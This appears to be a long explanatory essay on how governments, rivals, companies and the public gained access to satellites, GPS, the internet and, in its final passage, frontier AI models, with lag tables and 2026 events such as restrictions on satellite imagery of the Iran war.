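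Sputnik set the precedent that satellites could fly over other countries, because it crossed dozens of them and none protested. Four days after the launch, Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defence, told Eisenhower that the Russians might have done the United States a good turn. Vanguard blew up on its launch pad in December, and von Braun's team launched Explorer 1 eight weeks later. The Soviets gained enormous prestige by being first, but the Americans got the legal freedom they wanted and were the first to use it for spying.

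### Corona and Zenit

Eisenhower approved Corona, a joint satellite project of the CIA and the Air Force, in February 1958. A camera in orbit exposed a long roll of film, which wound into a capsule. The satellite dropped the capsule, a parachute opened, and an aircraft trailing a hook caught it over the Pacific. A dozen flights failed before the system worked. On August 19, 1960, an Air Force crew caught the first capsule with film in it. That roll covered more Soviet territory than U-2 spy planes had photographed in four years of flights, which had ended that May when the Soviets shot one down.

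A picture's resolution is roughly the size of the smallest object it can show separately. Corona's first camera had a resolution of about 12 metres, enough to find an airfield but not to identify the aircraft on it. Corona's pictures were the main evidence behind the 1961 estimate that ended the "missile gap". By 1967 Corona could show objects 1.8 metres across. Gambit, another American series, had reached a resolution of about a metre in 1963 by photographing smaller areas from lower orbits.

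The first Soviet spy satellite to return pictures, a Zenit, landed in April 1962, 20 months after the Corona capsule. It brought back its cameras as well as its film, in a capsule like the one that had carried Yuri Gagarin. By most accounts, the pictures had a resolution of 10 to 15 metres. That year Soviet diplomats asked the United Nations to outlaw spying from orbit. They dropped the demand in 1963, when Zenit flights were becoming routine. In the arms agreements of 1972, the American and Soviet governments promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites.

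The rivals could therefore look at each other's missile bases, but their own citizens could not. In 1978, Jimmy Carter became the first American president to publicly confirm that the country had photographic spy satellites. The government kept the Corona pictures secret until 1995.

### Landsat, SPOT and IKONOS

NASA launched the first Landsat, a civilian satellite for studying crops, forests and minerals, in July 1972. Anyone in the world could buy its pictures, but each pixel covered a square 80 metres wide, nearly the size of a football pitch. This was too coarse for counting tanks, which made Landsat easier for the intelligence agencies to accept. Later Landsats had 30-metre pixels. A classified 1978 directive kept American civilian satellites from taking pictures with a resolution finer than 10 metres.

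France launched SPOT 1 in February 1986, with a resolution of 10 metres in black and white, and set up a company to sell the pictures worldwide. Within months, newspapers and television stations used them to show the damaged reactor at Chernobyl. The Soviet Union began selling pictures with 5-metre resolution in 1987, and in 1992 Russian organisations offered 2-metre resolution pictures from military cameras.

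| Satellite | First pictures | Who could get them | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corona, first camera | August 1960 | US intelligence | About 12 m |
| Zenit | April 1962 | Soviet military | About 10–15 m |
| Gambit | July 1963 | US intelligence | About 1 m at best |
| Landsat 1 | July 1972 | Anyone | 80 m |
| SPOT 1 | February 1986 | Paying customers | 10 m |
| Russian military cameras | On sale from 1992 | Paying customers | 2 m |
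| IKONOS | October 1999 | Paying customers, within US limits | 1 m |
| WorldView-3 | August 2014 | Paying customers, within US limits | 0.31 m |

These foreign sales removed the reason for the American limit. As long as nobody else sold sharp pictures, banning American firms from selling them kept them from other countries. Once France and Russia were selling them, a hostile government could buy elsewhere, and the ban mainly cost American companies business. The US government could also attach conditions to an American firm's licence, but it had no authority over a French or Russian seller. The companies that built spy satellites were losing orders after the Cold War and pressed for permission to enter the market.

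President Reagan dropped the 10-metre limit in 1988, and in 1992 Congress made it easier to license private satellites. The decisive change came in March 1994, when President Clinton issued a policy allowing companies to sell pictures with one-metre resolution. In exchange, they had to keep records of what customers ordered and stop taking or selling pictures if the government invoked national security. This last condition became known as shutter control.

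Space Imaging, a company backed by Lockheed and other defence contractors, got a licence within weeks. It lost its first satellite in a failed launch, then put IKONOS into orbit in September 1999. In January 2000 the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, published IKONOS pictures of a North Korean missile base. The group pointed out that the base had no paved roads, which only an intelligence agency could have checked a few years earlier.

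The government soon found ways to limit what people saw without giving an order. According to CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026), when the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon bought all the available time on IKONOS, the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country at high resolution. The first month reportedly cost about $1.9 million. Ten years earlier, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the French company had stopped selling pictures of the area, which probably helped to hide the coalition's troop movements from Iraq. Both arrangements were simple because so few companies sold satellite images.

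The United States loosened its limit on satellite images of Israel as the number of sellers grew. A 1996 law barred American companies from selling images of Israel sharper than those available from foreign firms, which in practice meant a resolution limit of 2 metres. By the 2010s foreign firms were selling far sharper images, and in 2020 the government moved the limit to 0.4 metres.

### Telstar and the Communications Satellite Act

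AT&T designed, built and paid for Telstar, which NASA launched on July 10, 1962, for a fee of about $3 million. Telstar received a signal, amplified it and sent it on immediately. The armed forces' earlier communications satellites had recorded messages and replayed them later, and NASA had bounced signals off a large balloon. Within two weeks of the launch, audiences in Europe and America were watching each other's live television.

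AT&T planned to follow Telstar with a fleet of satellites. A satellite in Telstar's low orbit could connect Maine with Britain or France for only about twenty minutes at a time, so continuous service would have needed several dozen. The company already ran most American telephone service and had the money to build the system itself.

It never got the chance, because on August 31, seven weeks after the launch, President Kennedy signed the Communications Satellite Act. The act gave the American part of the international business to a new private company, Comsat. Telephone and telegraph carriers could own up to half of it, and the public could buy the rest. The carriers elected six of its fifteen directors, the other shareholders elected six, and the president appointed three. AT&T became the largest shareholder, with about 29 per cent, but could not control the company.

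The bill had been before Congress since the winter, so Telstar did not prompt it. Kennedy's officials wanted a worldwide system that would serve poor countries as well as the profitable Atlantic route, and they did not want AT&T to extend its telephone monopoly into space. Taxpayers had also paid to develop the rockets. A group of senators led by Estes Kefauver thought even Comsat was a gift to AT&T and argued for public ownership. They filibustered until the Senate voted to cut off debate for the first time since 1927.

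AT&T could do little about it, because it needed NASA's rockets to reach orbit and permission to use radio frequencies from the Federal Communications Commission, which already regulated its telephone business. Its satellite design was also about to become outdated. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it appears to stay still, and three can cover most of the world. Hughes Aircraft showed that this worked in 1963 and 1964, using NASA's Syncom satellites. Comsat chose a Hughes design, Early Bird, and launched it in April 1965.

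AT&T lost less than it appears to have, because regulators mostly required Comsat to sell its circuits to the carriers instead of directly to their customers. AT&T therefore kept its callers and its undersea cables. It sold its Comsat shares in the early 1970s. Other firms had to wait for the government to relax the rules. Western Union launched the first American domestic communications satellite in 1974, and PanAmSat started the first private international service in 1988. From 1979, households could legally install a dish without a licence.

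Among these technologies, Telstar is the clearest case of a firm gaining access first and the state then changing the rules. The government acted before AT&T had customers who depended on the system, and it controlled the only way into orbit.

### GPS

Satellite navigation began with Sputnik. Physicists at Johns Hopkins University worked out the satellite's orbit from the way the pitch of its radio signal changed as it passed, then realised that a ship could find its own position from a satellite whose orbit was known. The US Navy had Transit, a system based on this idea, in service by 1964 and allowed civilians to use it from 1967. Transit gave a ship a fix only every hour or so, which was too infrequent for aircraft.

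The Pentagon approved the Global Positioning System (GPS) in 1973 and launched the first GPS satellite in February 1978. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the exact time. The receiver works out how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light to get the distance. Three distances are enough to fix a position if the receiver's clock is perfect. But receivers use cheap clocks, and an error of a millionth of a second makes every distance wrong by 300 metres, so the receiver uses a fourth satellite to solve for the clock error.

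GPS had a precise signal for the military and a simpler one that civilians could also receive. On September 1, 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. Two weeks later the Reagan administration promised that civil aircraft could use GPS free of charge once it was ready. The first civilian receivers had already gone on sale to surveyors by about 1982, though people often date civilian GPS from this promise. The promise gave airlines and manufacturers a reason to invest, because it was a public commitment that the service would continue.

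The civilian GPS signal was much more accurate than its designers had expected, and the Pentagon worried that enemies would use it to aim weapons. In 1990 the Pentagon began deliberately varying the signal's timing, a policy it called Selective Availability, so that civilian positions could be wrong by up to 100 metres. Months later it had to switch the errors off for the Gulf War, because it had too few military receivers and had sent troops out with civilian ones.

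Civilians also found a way around Selective Availability. A station at a known location can compare its true position with the one GPS gives and broadcast the difference, which nearby receivers subtract. The US Coast Guard ran such a service for ships, so the government was paying both to degrade the signal and to correct it. Clinton ended Selective Availability in May 2000, after the military had shown that it could jam GPS over a particular region without affecting the rest of the world. Civilian accuracy improved overnight to between 10 and 20 metres.

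The United States let everyone use GPS for free, though selling access would have been very profitable. This did not reassure governments that depended on a foreign military's goodwill, and America's rivals still paid for their own systems. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite of its system, GLONASS, in October 1982. Russia completed it around the beginning of 1996, let most of it fail for lack of money, and restored it by 2011. The European Union started Galileo partly to avoid depending on the Pentagon, which lobbied against the project. Galileo began service in December 2016, and China completed the worldwide version of BeiDou in 2020. An ordinary phone now uses all four systems.

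### SpaceX and Starlink

AT&T depended on a government rocket in 1962, but the American government now depends on rockets from a private company, SpaceX. SpaceX made 165 of the world's roughly 320 attempts to reach orbit in 2025, and most of those flights carried its own Starlink satellites, which provide internet access. Wall reported in *Doomed SpaceX Starlink satellite photographed from orbit* that about 9,300 Starlinks were active at the end of 2025, about 65 per cent of all working satellites in orbit.

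The US government helped create this position. NASA gave SpaceX a $1.6 billion contract to supply the International Space Station in December 2008, when the company was close to bankruptcy. Each side now has leverage over the other. When President Trump and Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, quarreled in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts and Musk threatened to retire the capsule that takes NASA's astronauts to the station, but both backed down.

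Ukraine's army has come to depend on one firm's satellites. On the day of the invasion in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled a satellite network that Ukrainian forces used, and Starlink terminals arrived within days. Ukrainian units use them to talk to headquarters and send back video from drones. Later in 2022, Musk refused a request to turn on coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. In July 2025, a fault took Starlink down for two and a half hours, and Ukraine's drone commander said the outage affected the whole front. Ukraine's government pays for only some of the service. Poland and the Pentagon are among the other buyers, but none of the governments paying for access can control the system.

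SpaceX can't fully control who uses Starlink either. Russian troops got terminals through smugglers, and in February 2026 SpaceX began blocking unregistered ones at Ukraine's request. In November the Washington Post cited a source who said Iran had used Starlink to run drone strikes on American forces after the United States disrupted Iran's other communications, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026).

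Amazon, the Chinese state and the Franco-British operator Eutelsat all have networks in orbit that compete with Starlink, and the European Union has ordered one. None is nearly as large. Internet satellites are no longer hard to build, but SpaceX launches far more cheaply and often than anyone else, and some of its competitors have had to buy launches on its rockets.

### The war on Iran and the missing pictures

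The commercial imaging industry grew quickly in the 2010s. CSET's *Eyes Wide Open*, a Georgetown University study of the American market, found that around 2015 entrepreneurs were founding companies ten times as fast as a decade earlier. It attributes this to miniaturised electronics, cheaper launches, venture capital and stable regulation. One of the new companies, Planet Labs of California, has more than 200 satellites and can photograph most of the Earth's land every day.

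The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. In the first days of the war, news organisations used commercial satellite images, many of them from Planet, to show damage to American bases and to establish that a strike on a school in Minab, which killed about 175 people, had probably been American. The Pentagon had at first disputed this. On March 6 Planet began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf by four days. Less than a week later it increased the delay to two weeks and extended it to cover Iran.

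On April 4 Planet told customers that it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding region, going back to March 9. Planet said that the US government had asked all imagery providers to do this (Shakil, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, 2026). Its main American competitor, Vantor, also restricted images of the region, but said that the government had not contacted it and that it was applying a longstanding policy. The two statements are hard to reconcile. Both companies have large contracts with American military and intelligence agencies (GIJN, *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War*, 2026), so Vantor may not have needed to be asked.

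Washington made a voluntary request, as it did two months later when it asked AI companies to submit new models before release. It could have issued an order under a power known as shutter control. CJR reports that the government has never formally used this power, and that rules adopted in 2020 require any restriction to cover the smallest area and shortest period necessary. An informal request did not have to meet that requirement. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reports that the eventual restrictions also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon.

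The official concern was that Iran would use the pictures to aim at American troops. That fear is reasonable in the first hours after a base receives new aircraft, but a poor reason for withholding month-old pictures. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay "solves the targeting problem", and guessed that embarrassment was the reason for the longer ban. In May, CJR found no evidence that Iran had used pictures from any American company.

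Iran had other suppliers. In May the United States sanctioned three Chinese firms for providing it with satellite images, and one of them had reportedly built and launched a satellite that Iran acquired in 2024. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered images of the places American firms had stopped covering. Iran also published images of its own. Kelevitch (2026) recounts in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* that the Washington Post took 128 images from Iranian state-affiliated media, checked 109 of them against European images, and counted 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites.

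The European pictures came from Copernicus, a public programme that releases them for free. Its Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of 10 metres, so for much of 2026 many newsrooms had to rely on images no sharper than those SPOT 1 took in 1986. Some paid for better images from Airbus. Columbro (2026), in *Se si spengono i satelliti*, notes that careful analysis of free images can sometimes replace commercial ones, for example in estimating damage to buildings, but that free images cannot show people crowding around an aid station. In May, American officials asked the European Union to slow the release of Copernicus pictures of the Gulf, and in July it agreed to a delay of 24 hours (Al Arabiya, *EU grants US request to delay satellite images’ release*, 2026).

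Planet began restoring access by early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). In October, Apollo Mapping, which resells images, told customers in its *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that the areas it could not supply had shrunk significantly. In late November, Militarnyi still described Planet's service as only partly restored. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a new plan to regulate imaging companies that work with the government.

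In the longer term, this may create more foreign suppliers, as the old limits did in the 1980s. The United Arab Emirates now has five radar satellites that can show objects 25 centimetres across, and the US government cannot switch them off. Kelevitch warns against calling this independence, since the Emirates built the satellites with a Finnish company and Finland is bound by European export rules. But a country with suppliers in Finland, China and Turkey is harder to cut off than one that buys only from California.

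### The three lags

| Kind of satellite | Rival lag | Commercial lag | Public lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any satellite, from Sputnik, October 1957 | Just under four months: Explorer 1, January 1958 | Four years and nine months: Telstar, July 1962 | Still running: launching one requires a government licence |
| Photography, from Corona, August 1960 | 20 months: Zenit, April 1962 | 12 years: Landsat pictures on sale, 1972 | 12 years: the same pictures |
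| Photography at about 1 metre, from Gambit, July 1963 | Uncertain: Soviet resolutions are poorly documented | 36 years: IKONOS, September 1999 | 36 years: the same pictures |
| Live communications, from Telstar, July 1962 | Five months: NASA's Relay, built by RCA, December 1962 | None: AT&T was a private firm | 17 years: home dishes without a licence, 1979 |
| GPS, from its first satellite, February 1978 | Four years and eight months: first GLONASS satellite, October 1982 | About four years: receivers on sale to surveyors | 11 years: first handheld receiver, 1989; 22 years at full accuracy, May 2000 |

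The Soviet Union did not match Telstar until April 1965, with the Molniya satellite, but AT&T's competitors were other American companies and the US government. The public lag for launching is also less strict than it looks, because in December 1961 a group of Californian radio amateurs put their own small satellite into orbit as spare cargo on a Corona flight.

A single date of access fits photography less well than any other use of satellites. Private customers gained access to sharp images in 1999, but by April 2026 they had largely lost access to images of the Gulf, because they relied on the satellites of companies whose biggest customer was a government at war.

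## The internet

The internet grew out of ARPANET, a network that the Pentagon's research agency built to connect computers at universities and laboratories. The first message was sent on October 29, 1969, and for the next twenty years hardly anyone outside research and government could use the network. The US government then deliberately handed it over to private companies, completing the transfer in 1995. Most of the money made from the internet went to firms that didn't exist when ARPANET began, and a few of them now dominate internet services.

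### Packets

In the 1960s, a telephone line was occupied from end to end for the whole call, even when nobody was speaking. This was wasteful for computers, which send short bursts of data with long gaps between them. Packet switching cuts a message into small pieces and adds a header to each, giving its destination and place in the message. Small computers along the way read the header and pass the packet on, and the receiving computer puts the pieces back in order. Each packet occupies a line only for a moment, so many users can share it. If a packet goes missing, the sender repeats only that packet. *Packet Switching*, a history of the British work, points out that the method also needs fewer lines. Connecting six computers directly to one another takes 15 lines, but connecting them all to one switch takes six.

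Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, designed such a network for the US Air Force in the early 1960s. He wanted commanders to be able to communicate after a nuclear attack, so that they would not feel forced to launch missiles at the first warning. Donald Davies of Britain's National Physical Laboratory had the same idea in 1965 without knowing about Baran's work. Davies wanted to make it cheaper to use a computer from a distance, and he introduced the word "packet". *A Brief History of the Internet* (Leiner, Cerf and colleagues, 1999) adds a third independent line of work at MIT, where Leonard Kleinrock published on the theory in 1961. Kleinrock co-wrote the paper, and Davies later disputed his claim.

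RAND published eleven volumes on Baran's design in 1964, and he and his colleagues chose not to classify or patent it. Baran thought the United States would be safer if the Soviet Union also had communications that could survive an attack.

Baran never got to build his network. It would have cost about $60 million and served 100,000 users, according to The Conversation's *How the internet was born*. AT&T turned it down in 1965, and Baran recalled the company's view as "damned if we are going to set up any competitor to ourselves". By his account, the Air Force still wanted to go ahead, but the Pentagon assigned the job to an agency he thought would botch it, so he and an ally at the Pentagon let the plan drop.

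Parts of the network Davies built were working in early 1969, some months before ARPANET, though it covered only his laboratory's site. In 1965 he had asked the Post Office, which ran Britain's telephones, to build a national network, but it did not formally start even a trial service until April 1977. ARPANET was the first general-purpose packet network to connect computers hundreds of miles apart, so the Pentagon and its researchers had first access. They wanted to use each other's expensive computers, a more ordinary purpose than Baran's.

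### Who could connect

| Date | Change | Connected computers |
|---|---|---|
| December 1969 | ARPANET links four research sites | 4 |
| 1981 | CSNET opens to other computer scientists | 213 (August) |
| 1983 | Military users move to a separate network | 562 (August) |
| 1986 | NSFNET opens to universities generally | 5,089 (November) |
| 1991 | Private networks start exchanging business traffic | 617,000 (October) |
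| 1993 | CERN gives up its rights to the web | 2,056,000 (October) |
| 1995 | NSFNET's main network closes | About 5 million (January) |

The counts from 1981 to 1991 come from *Internet Growth (1981-1991)* (Lottor, 1992). Lottor considered his later figures minimums because some sites did not let him count their machines. The 1993 figure comes from *Number of hosts connected to the Internet, from 1981 through 1994* (Savetz, 1994).

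Early on, a university needed Pentagon research money to join ARPANET. *Networking*, from History of Computer Communications, counts 20 of the network's 46 sites in June 1974 at government agencies (mostly military), 14 at universities, 7 at contractors and 5 at companies. At the end of the 1970s, only about 15 of some 120 American computer science departments had a connection.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funded CSNET for computer science departments without access to ARPANET. In 1981, DARPA agreed to let CSNET's traffic share ARPANET's lines without metering it. In 1983, the Pentagon moved its operational users to a separate network, MILNET, and left ARPANET to researchers. In the mid-1980s, NSF began building NSFNET, whose main network, or backbone, connected regional networks across the country. A university that took NSF money for a connection had to make that connection available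 to all qualified users on campus, whatever their subject.

NSF did not allow ordinary business on the backbone. Partan (1992), an engineer at the network company UUNET, posted the full rule to a mailing list. Companies' research departments could use the backbone for open scholarly work, and anyone could announce a new product for researchers, "but not advertising of any kind". The rule also banned paid consulting, running a campus shop and selling tickets to sports events.

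NSF meant the ban to help business. It encouraged the regional networks to find commercial customers but would not carry those customers' traffic across the country, so others had to build long-distance lines for it. The Internet Society's online history describes this result as intended. By 1990 two companies, PSI and UUNET, were selling connections. In 1991 they and a Californian network set up the Commercial Internet Exchange to exchange business traffic without using the backbone. Ordinary people had also begun to get online through The World, a small company near Boston that had been selling dial-up access since November 1989.

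Government planners had wanted industry to take over the network for some time. *Commercialization of the Internet* (Kahin, 1990), a report based on a Harvard workshop, quotes the expectation in a 1989 federal plan that companies would "supplant the government" in providing it. It also warns that a free backbone discouraged private investment because companies could not compete with it. According to the report, NSF paid less than $3 million of the backbone's annual cost of about $10 million, and the state of Michigan paid $1 million. IBM and the telephone company MCI covered the rest by supplying services.

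IBM and MCI wanted a return on their contributions to NSF's backbone network. With Merit, the Michigan university network that ran the backbone, they formed a company that began selling commercial access over the same lines in 1991. PSI and UUNET complained that their competitors were getting a public asset for private use, and Congress held hearings in 1992. NSF's solution was to close the backbone in April 1995 and give the money to the regional networks, which could buy long-distance service from any company.

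### Why the US government let it go

ARPANET cost about $10 million in its first four years, roughly 1 per cent of ARPA's spending. The Pentagon tried to transfer it to a private company almost as soon as it worked. Larry Roberts, who ran the project, realised in 1971 that a research agency had no legal authority to operate a communications service, so he approached AT&T and BBN, the firm that had built the network's switches.

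People who were involved disagree about what AT&T was offered. Roberts said that he formally approached the company, that its Washington office liked the idea because ARPANET leased so many lines, and that Bell Labs decided it did not fit AT&T's plans. Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's protocols, writes in *New journal article on IMPs, modems and gateways* (2019) that as far as he knows AT&T was only invited to take part. Roberts's account is probably more reliable, because he made the approach himself and had already described the offer in print in 1978. According to a note from a 1970 panel, AT&T was also reluctant because it could not guarantee the privacy of customers' data that passed through a third party's switches.

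AT&T had a profitable telephone network and saw little demand for anything else. According to *History of Tier 1 Networks*, AT&T discussed one packet network in the 1970s and announced another, but put neither into service. It launched a data network in 1983, when it was too late to catch up.

BBN set up a subsidiary, Telenet, to sell packet switching to businesses, and Roberts left the Pentagon to run it. The Pentagon also paid for a study of what to do with ARPANET, which Baran and Cerf worked on. Their January 1974 report recommended a consortium open to any company, because they feared that a few firms would dominate packet switching. Officials rejected the idea and gave ARPANET to a military communications agency in July 1975.

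The Pentagon thus kept the network for the time being but let others have the technology. From 1969, researchers had written up its communication rules, or protocols, in memos that anyone could read. In 1974 Cerf and Robert Kahn of DARPA published the design of a new set, later named TCP/IP. IP gives every computer an address and forwards packets to it, while TCP checks that all the packets have arrived and has missing ones resent. Any network could join, whatever equipment it used internally. DARPA paid a London university to write one of the first versions and paid the University of California, Berkeley, to build TCP/IP into Unix, an operating system that many computer scientists used. In 1985 about 50 of the inventors spent three days explaining the protocols to 250 people from equipment makers, who were surprised at how much the inventors were willing to reveal.

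The military lost little from this openness. A network becomes more useful to its first members as others join, whereas a country with an atomic bomb loses some of its advantage when another country gets one. As with computers, the armed forces stood to gain from a large commercial industry. They could also keep their own traffic separate, as they did with MILNET. Lottor found that by January 1992, 27,492 computers on the internet had military addresses, less than 4 per cent of the total, and 181,361 had commercial ones.

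### The web

Most people came to the internet through the World Wide Web, which the British computer scientist Tim Berners-Lee invented at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. He had it working by the end of 1990 and offered the software to anyone on the internet in August 1991.

On April 30, 1993, CERN gave up its rights to the web's basic software, so that companies could build on it without paying or fearing a lawsuit. That spring, the University of Minnesota announced that it would charge some users of Gopher, a similar system that had more users than the web, and many developers moved to the web. The same year, a team at an NSF-funded centre at the University of Illinois released the Mosaic browser, and several of its programmers left to start Netscape. Browsers soon used encryption to protect card numbers, which let people shop online.

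CERN had no plans to sell software, and giving it away helped physicists in many countries work together. CERN became famous for the web but made almost no money from it.

### Cyclades and the Soviet plans

France had a network that was in some ways better designed than ARPANET. Louis Pouzin's Cyclades, which a government computing institute first demonstrated in November 1973, made the computers at each end check for lost packets. This let the network itself be very simple, and Cerf and Kahn used the idea in TCP/IP. The French telephone authority preferred a system that gave it more control over each connection, and opened one in 1978. The government cut funding for Cyclades, which closed in 1981.

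The telephone authority then built Minitel, an online service with small terminals that it gave to telephone subscribers. From 1982, French people could use it to look up phone numbers, and soon also to book trains and chat with strangers. By 1993 there were more than six million terminals, about three for every computer on the internet. The French public had a network years before most Americans could use the internet. But Minitel depended on one operator in one country, and few foreigners had a reason to join. It closed in 2012.

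The Soviet Union had computer networks for air and missile defence but never built a national civilian one. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, an army computer scientist, proposed letting economic planners use military computers when the armed forces did not need them. He lost his post and his party membership. Viktor Glushkov, who ran a computing institute in Kiev, spent much of the 1960s planning a network of thousands of computer centres to manage the whole economy. The finance minister opposed it, partly because it would have given a rival agency more power. In October 1970 the Politburo approved only a reduced version, and ministries kept building separate systems that could not communicate with each other.

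ARPANET was cheap, so money does not explain the difference. Glushkov's network needed every ministry to agree and would have exposed their figures to outsiders, whereas ARPANET began with four sites that had little to lose by joining. The French authority built a successful network and kept control of it, which probably limited how far it could spread.

### Who gained

The companies that first sold access to the network had mixed results. BBN invested $5.3 million in Telenet and received $13.9 million when a telephone company bought Telenet in 1979. PSI went bankrupt in 2001, and WorldCom, which had acquired UUNET, went bankrupt in 2002. The largest fortunes came from services that ran on the network. Amazon was founded in 1994, Google in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, 35 years after the first ARPANET message. As with the first electronic computers, taxpayers had paid for the risky early work,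 including $200 million for NSFNET.

The evidence that the American state also gained lasting power is mixed. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, argues that the state kept access to the means of deciding how the internet works, because the internet's protocols came out of public research. But the government could not simply order changes to those protocols. When it asked the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body of engineers that maintains them, to make wiretapping easier, the engineers refused. Vermeer notes that the government regained some control by regulating physical equipment. American law requires telephone and internet companies to build in a way for police to listen. In 2024, Chinese hackers got into the systems that several of these companies used for wiretaps, the kind of harm the engineers had warned about.

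The US government's clearest inheritance from ARPANET was authority over internet names and addresses. It passed the day-to-day work to a non-profit, ICANN, in 1998 and gave up its supervision in 2016. It still has some power over names because the company that runs the .com directory is in Virginia. American courts can order the company to redirect a website, and officials have seized thousands of domain names this way.

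Surveillance and jurisdiction matter more. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting foreigners' messages from Google, Facebook, Microsoft and others, and copying traffic from cables that crossed the United States. Under a 2018 law, American companies must hand over data that a court demands even if they store it abroad. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft e-mail account after President Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court, but the court decided that year to switch to German software.

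This power depends mostly on where the companies are. Britain and France had packet networks almost as early as the United States but produced no company like Google, so they have no comparable control over other countries' data. China got a full internet connection only in 1994. It blocked many American services, built its own companies and now has far more control over what its citizens do online than the US government does. Early access helped the American firms indirectly, since Google began as a research project at Stanford, an early ARPANET site, with some NSF money. A large home market and plenty of investors probably helped them more.

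### Search, cloud and social platforms

| Service | Leaders | Position in 2025 | Launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Google | About 90% of searches worldwide | 1998 |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 29%, 20% and 13% of world spending | 2006–10 |
| Social networks and messaging | Meta | About 3.5 billion users a day | 2004 |

The search figure comes from StatCounter, which tracks web traffic, and the cloud figures come from Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm. The last figure comes from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. About six billion people were online in 2025, so more than half of them used one of Meta's services every day.

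Cloud companies rent out computing power, and many firms that seem independent rely on the same one. On October 20, 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia interrupted Snapchat, the messaging service Signal, several British banks and thousands of other sites. The internet is designed to route data around a broken line, but it cannot replace the computers that the data is meant to reach.

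Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026) argues that the openness that let companies such as Google and Facebook start also let them grow dominant. Openness helps explain their rise, since neither needed a network owner's permission to reach customers, and both overtook larger competitors. But openness alone would not have kept later competitors out. Google's size gave it more searches to learn from, and it paid other companies $26.3 billion in 2021 to make it the default search engine on phones and browsers. Facebook benefited because people join social networks their friends already use, and regulators allowed it to buy Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014.

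E-mail protocols are public, so a Gmail user can write to someone on any other service and can leave Gmail without losing touch with people. For years, by contrast, WhatsApp users could write only to other WhatsApp users. TCP/IP requires networks to exchange packets, but it does not require the services that use them to exchange messages, contacts or search data. Anyone could therefore start a service on the internet, and that service could be closed to users of other services. Something similar could happen with open-weight AI models if anyone may download them but only a few companies can afford to run them for millions of people.

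Governments have begun to force some of the services to open up to competitors. Under a European law, Meta started letting WhatsApp users in Europe exchange messages with people on two small outside services in November 2025. An American judge ruled in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in search. In 2025 he ordered it to share some data with competitors but declined to break it up, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with it. Another judge found in November 2025 that Meta did not have a monopoly, since it now competed with TikTok and YouTube. New services can still grow very large on an open network, although YouTube belongs to Google and TikTok had a rich Chinese parent company to pay for its advertising.

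### The three lags

These lags start with ARPANET's first message in October 1969, except for the web, which is counted from December 1990.

| Lag | Reading | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Rival lag | Two to four years | Norwegian trial network, 1971–72; Cyclades, November 1973 |
| Commercial lag, packet switching | Nearly six years | Telenet opens, August 1975 |
| Commercial lag, the internet | About 21 and a half years | Companies exchange business traffic, 1991 |
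| Public lag, the internet | 20 years, or 25 and a half without NSF's rule | Dial-up access, November 1989; NSFNET backbone closes, April 1995 |
| Public lag, the web | Eight months | Software released, August 1991 |

The Norwegian and French engineers were only loosely rivals of the Americans, because they shared ideas with them. Packet switching was commercialized quickly because Roberts could take what he knew to a private company. Businesses waited much longer for the internet, mainly because the government paid for the central network and decided what people could use it for.

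## Who gets first access to frontier AI models

Private companies trained today's most capable AI models, mostly with investors' money, and their own employees use each new model first. In 2026 the US government began to influence who gets access next. In June it imposed export controls that led Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to take its two newest models offline. Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to hold back a new model, which only about twenty customers could use at first.

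The companies built on decades of university research, much of it publicly funded, but they themselves paid for the expensive work of training the models. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit funded by donations, and in 2019 it took $1 billion from Microsoft. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, also with private money. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but all four already had the models it wanted to use.

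### Finished but not released

A developer can use a new model for months before its customers can. This internal deployment gives the company time to test the model for dangers and to set up enough computers to serve the public. Meanwhile, its staff can use the model to write code and help develop the next one. Outsiders usually learn how long this period lasted only if the company tells them.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. It published only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full one for spam and fake news. It released the full model that November. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had trained their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of computing, and put it online.

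OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, on March 14, 2023. Some outsiders had access before the release. Microsoft had been running it in its Bing search engine since February, and a few launch customers had already built products with it. One was the government of Iceland, which wanted help preserving the Icelandic language. The US government had no formal early access until August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a Commerce Department institute test major new models before release.

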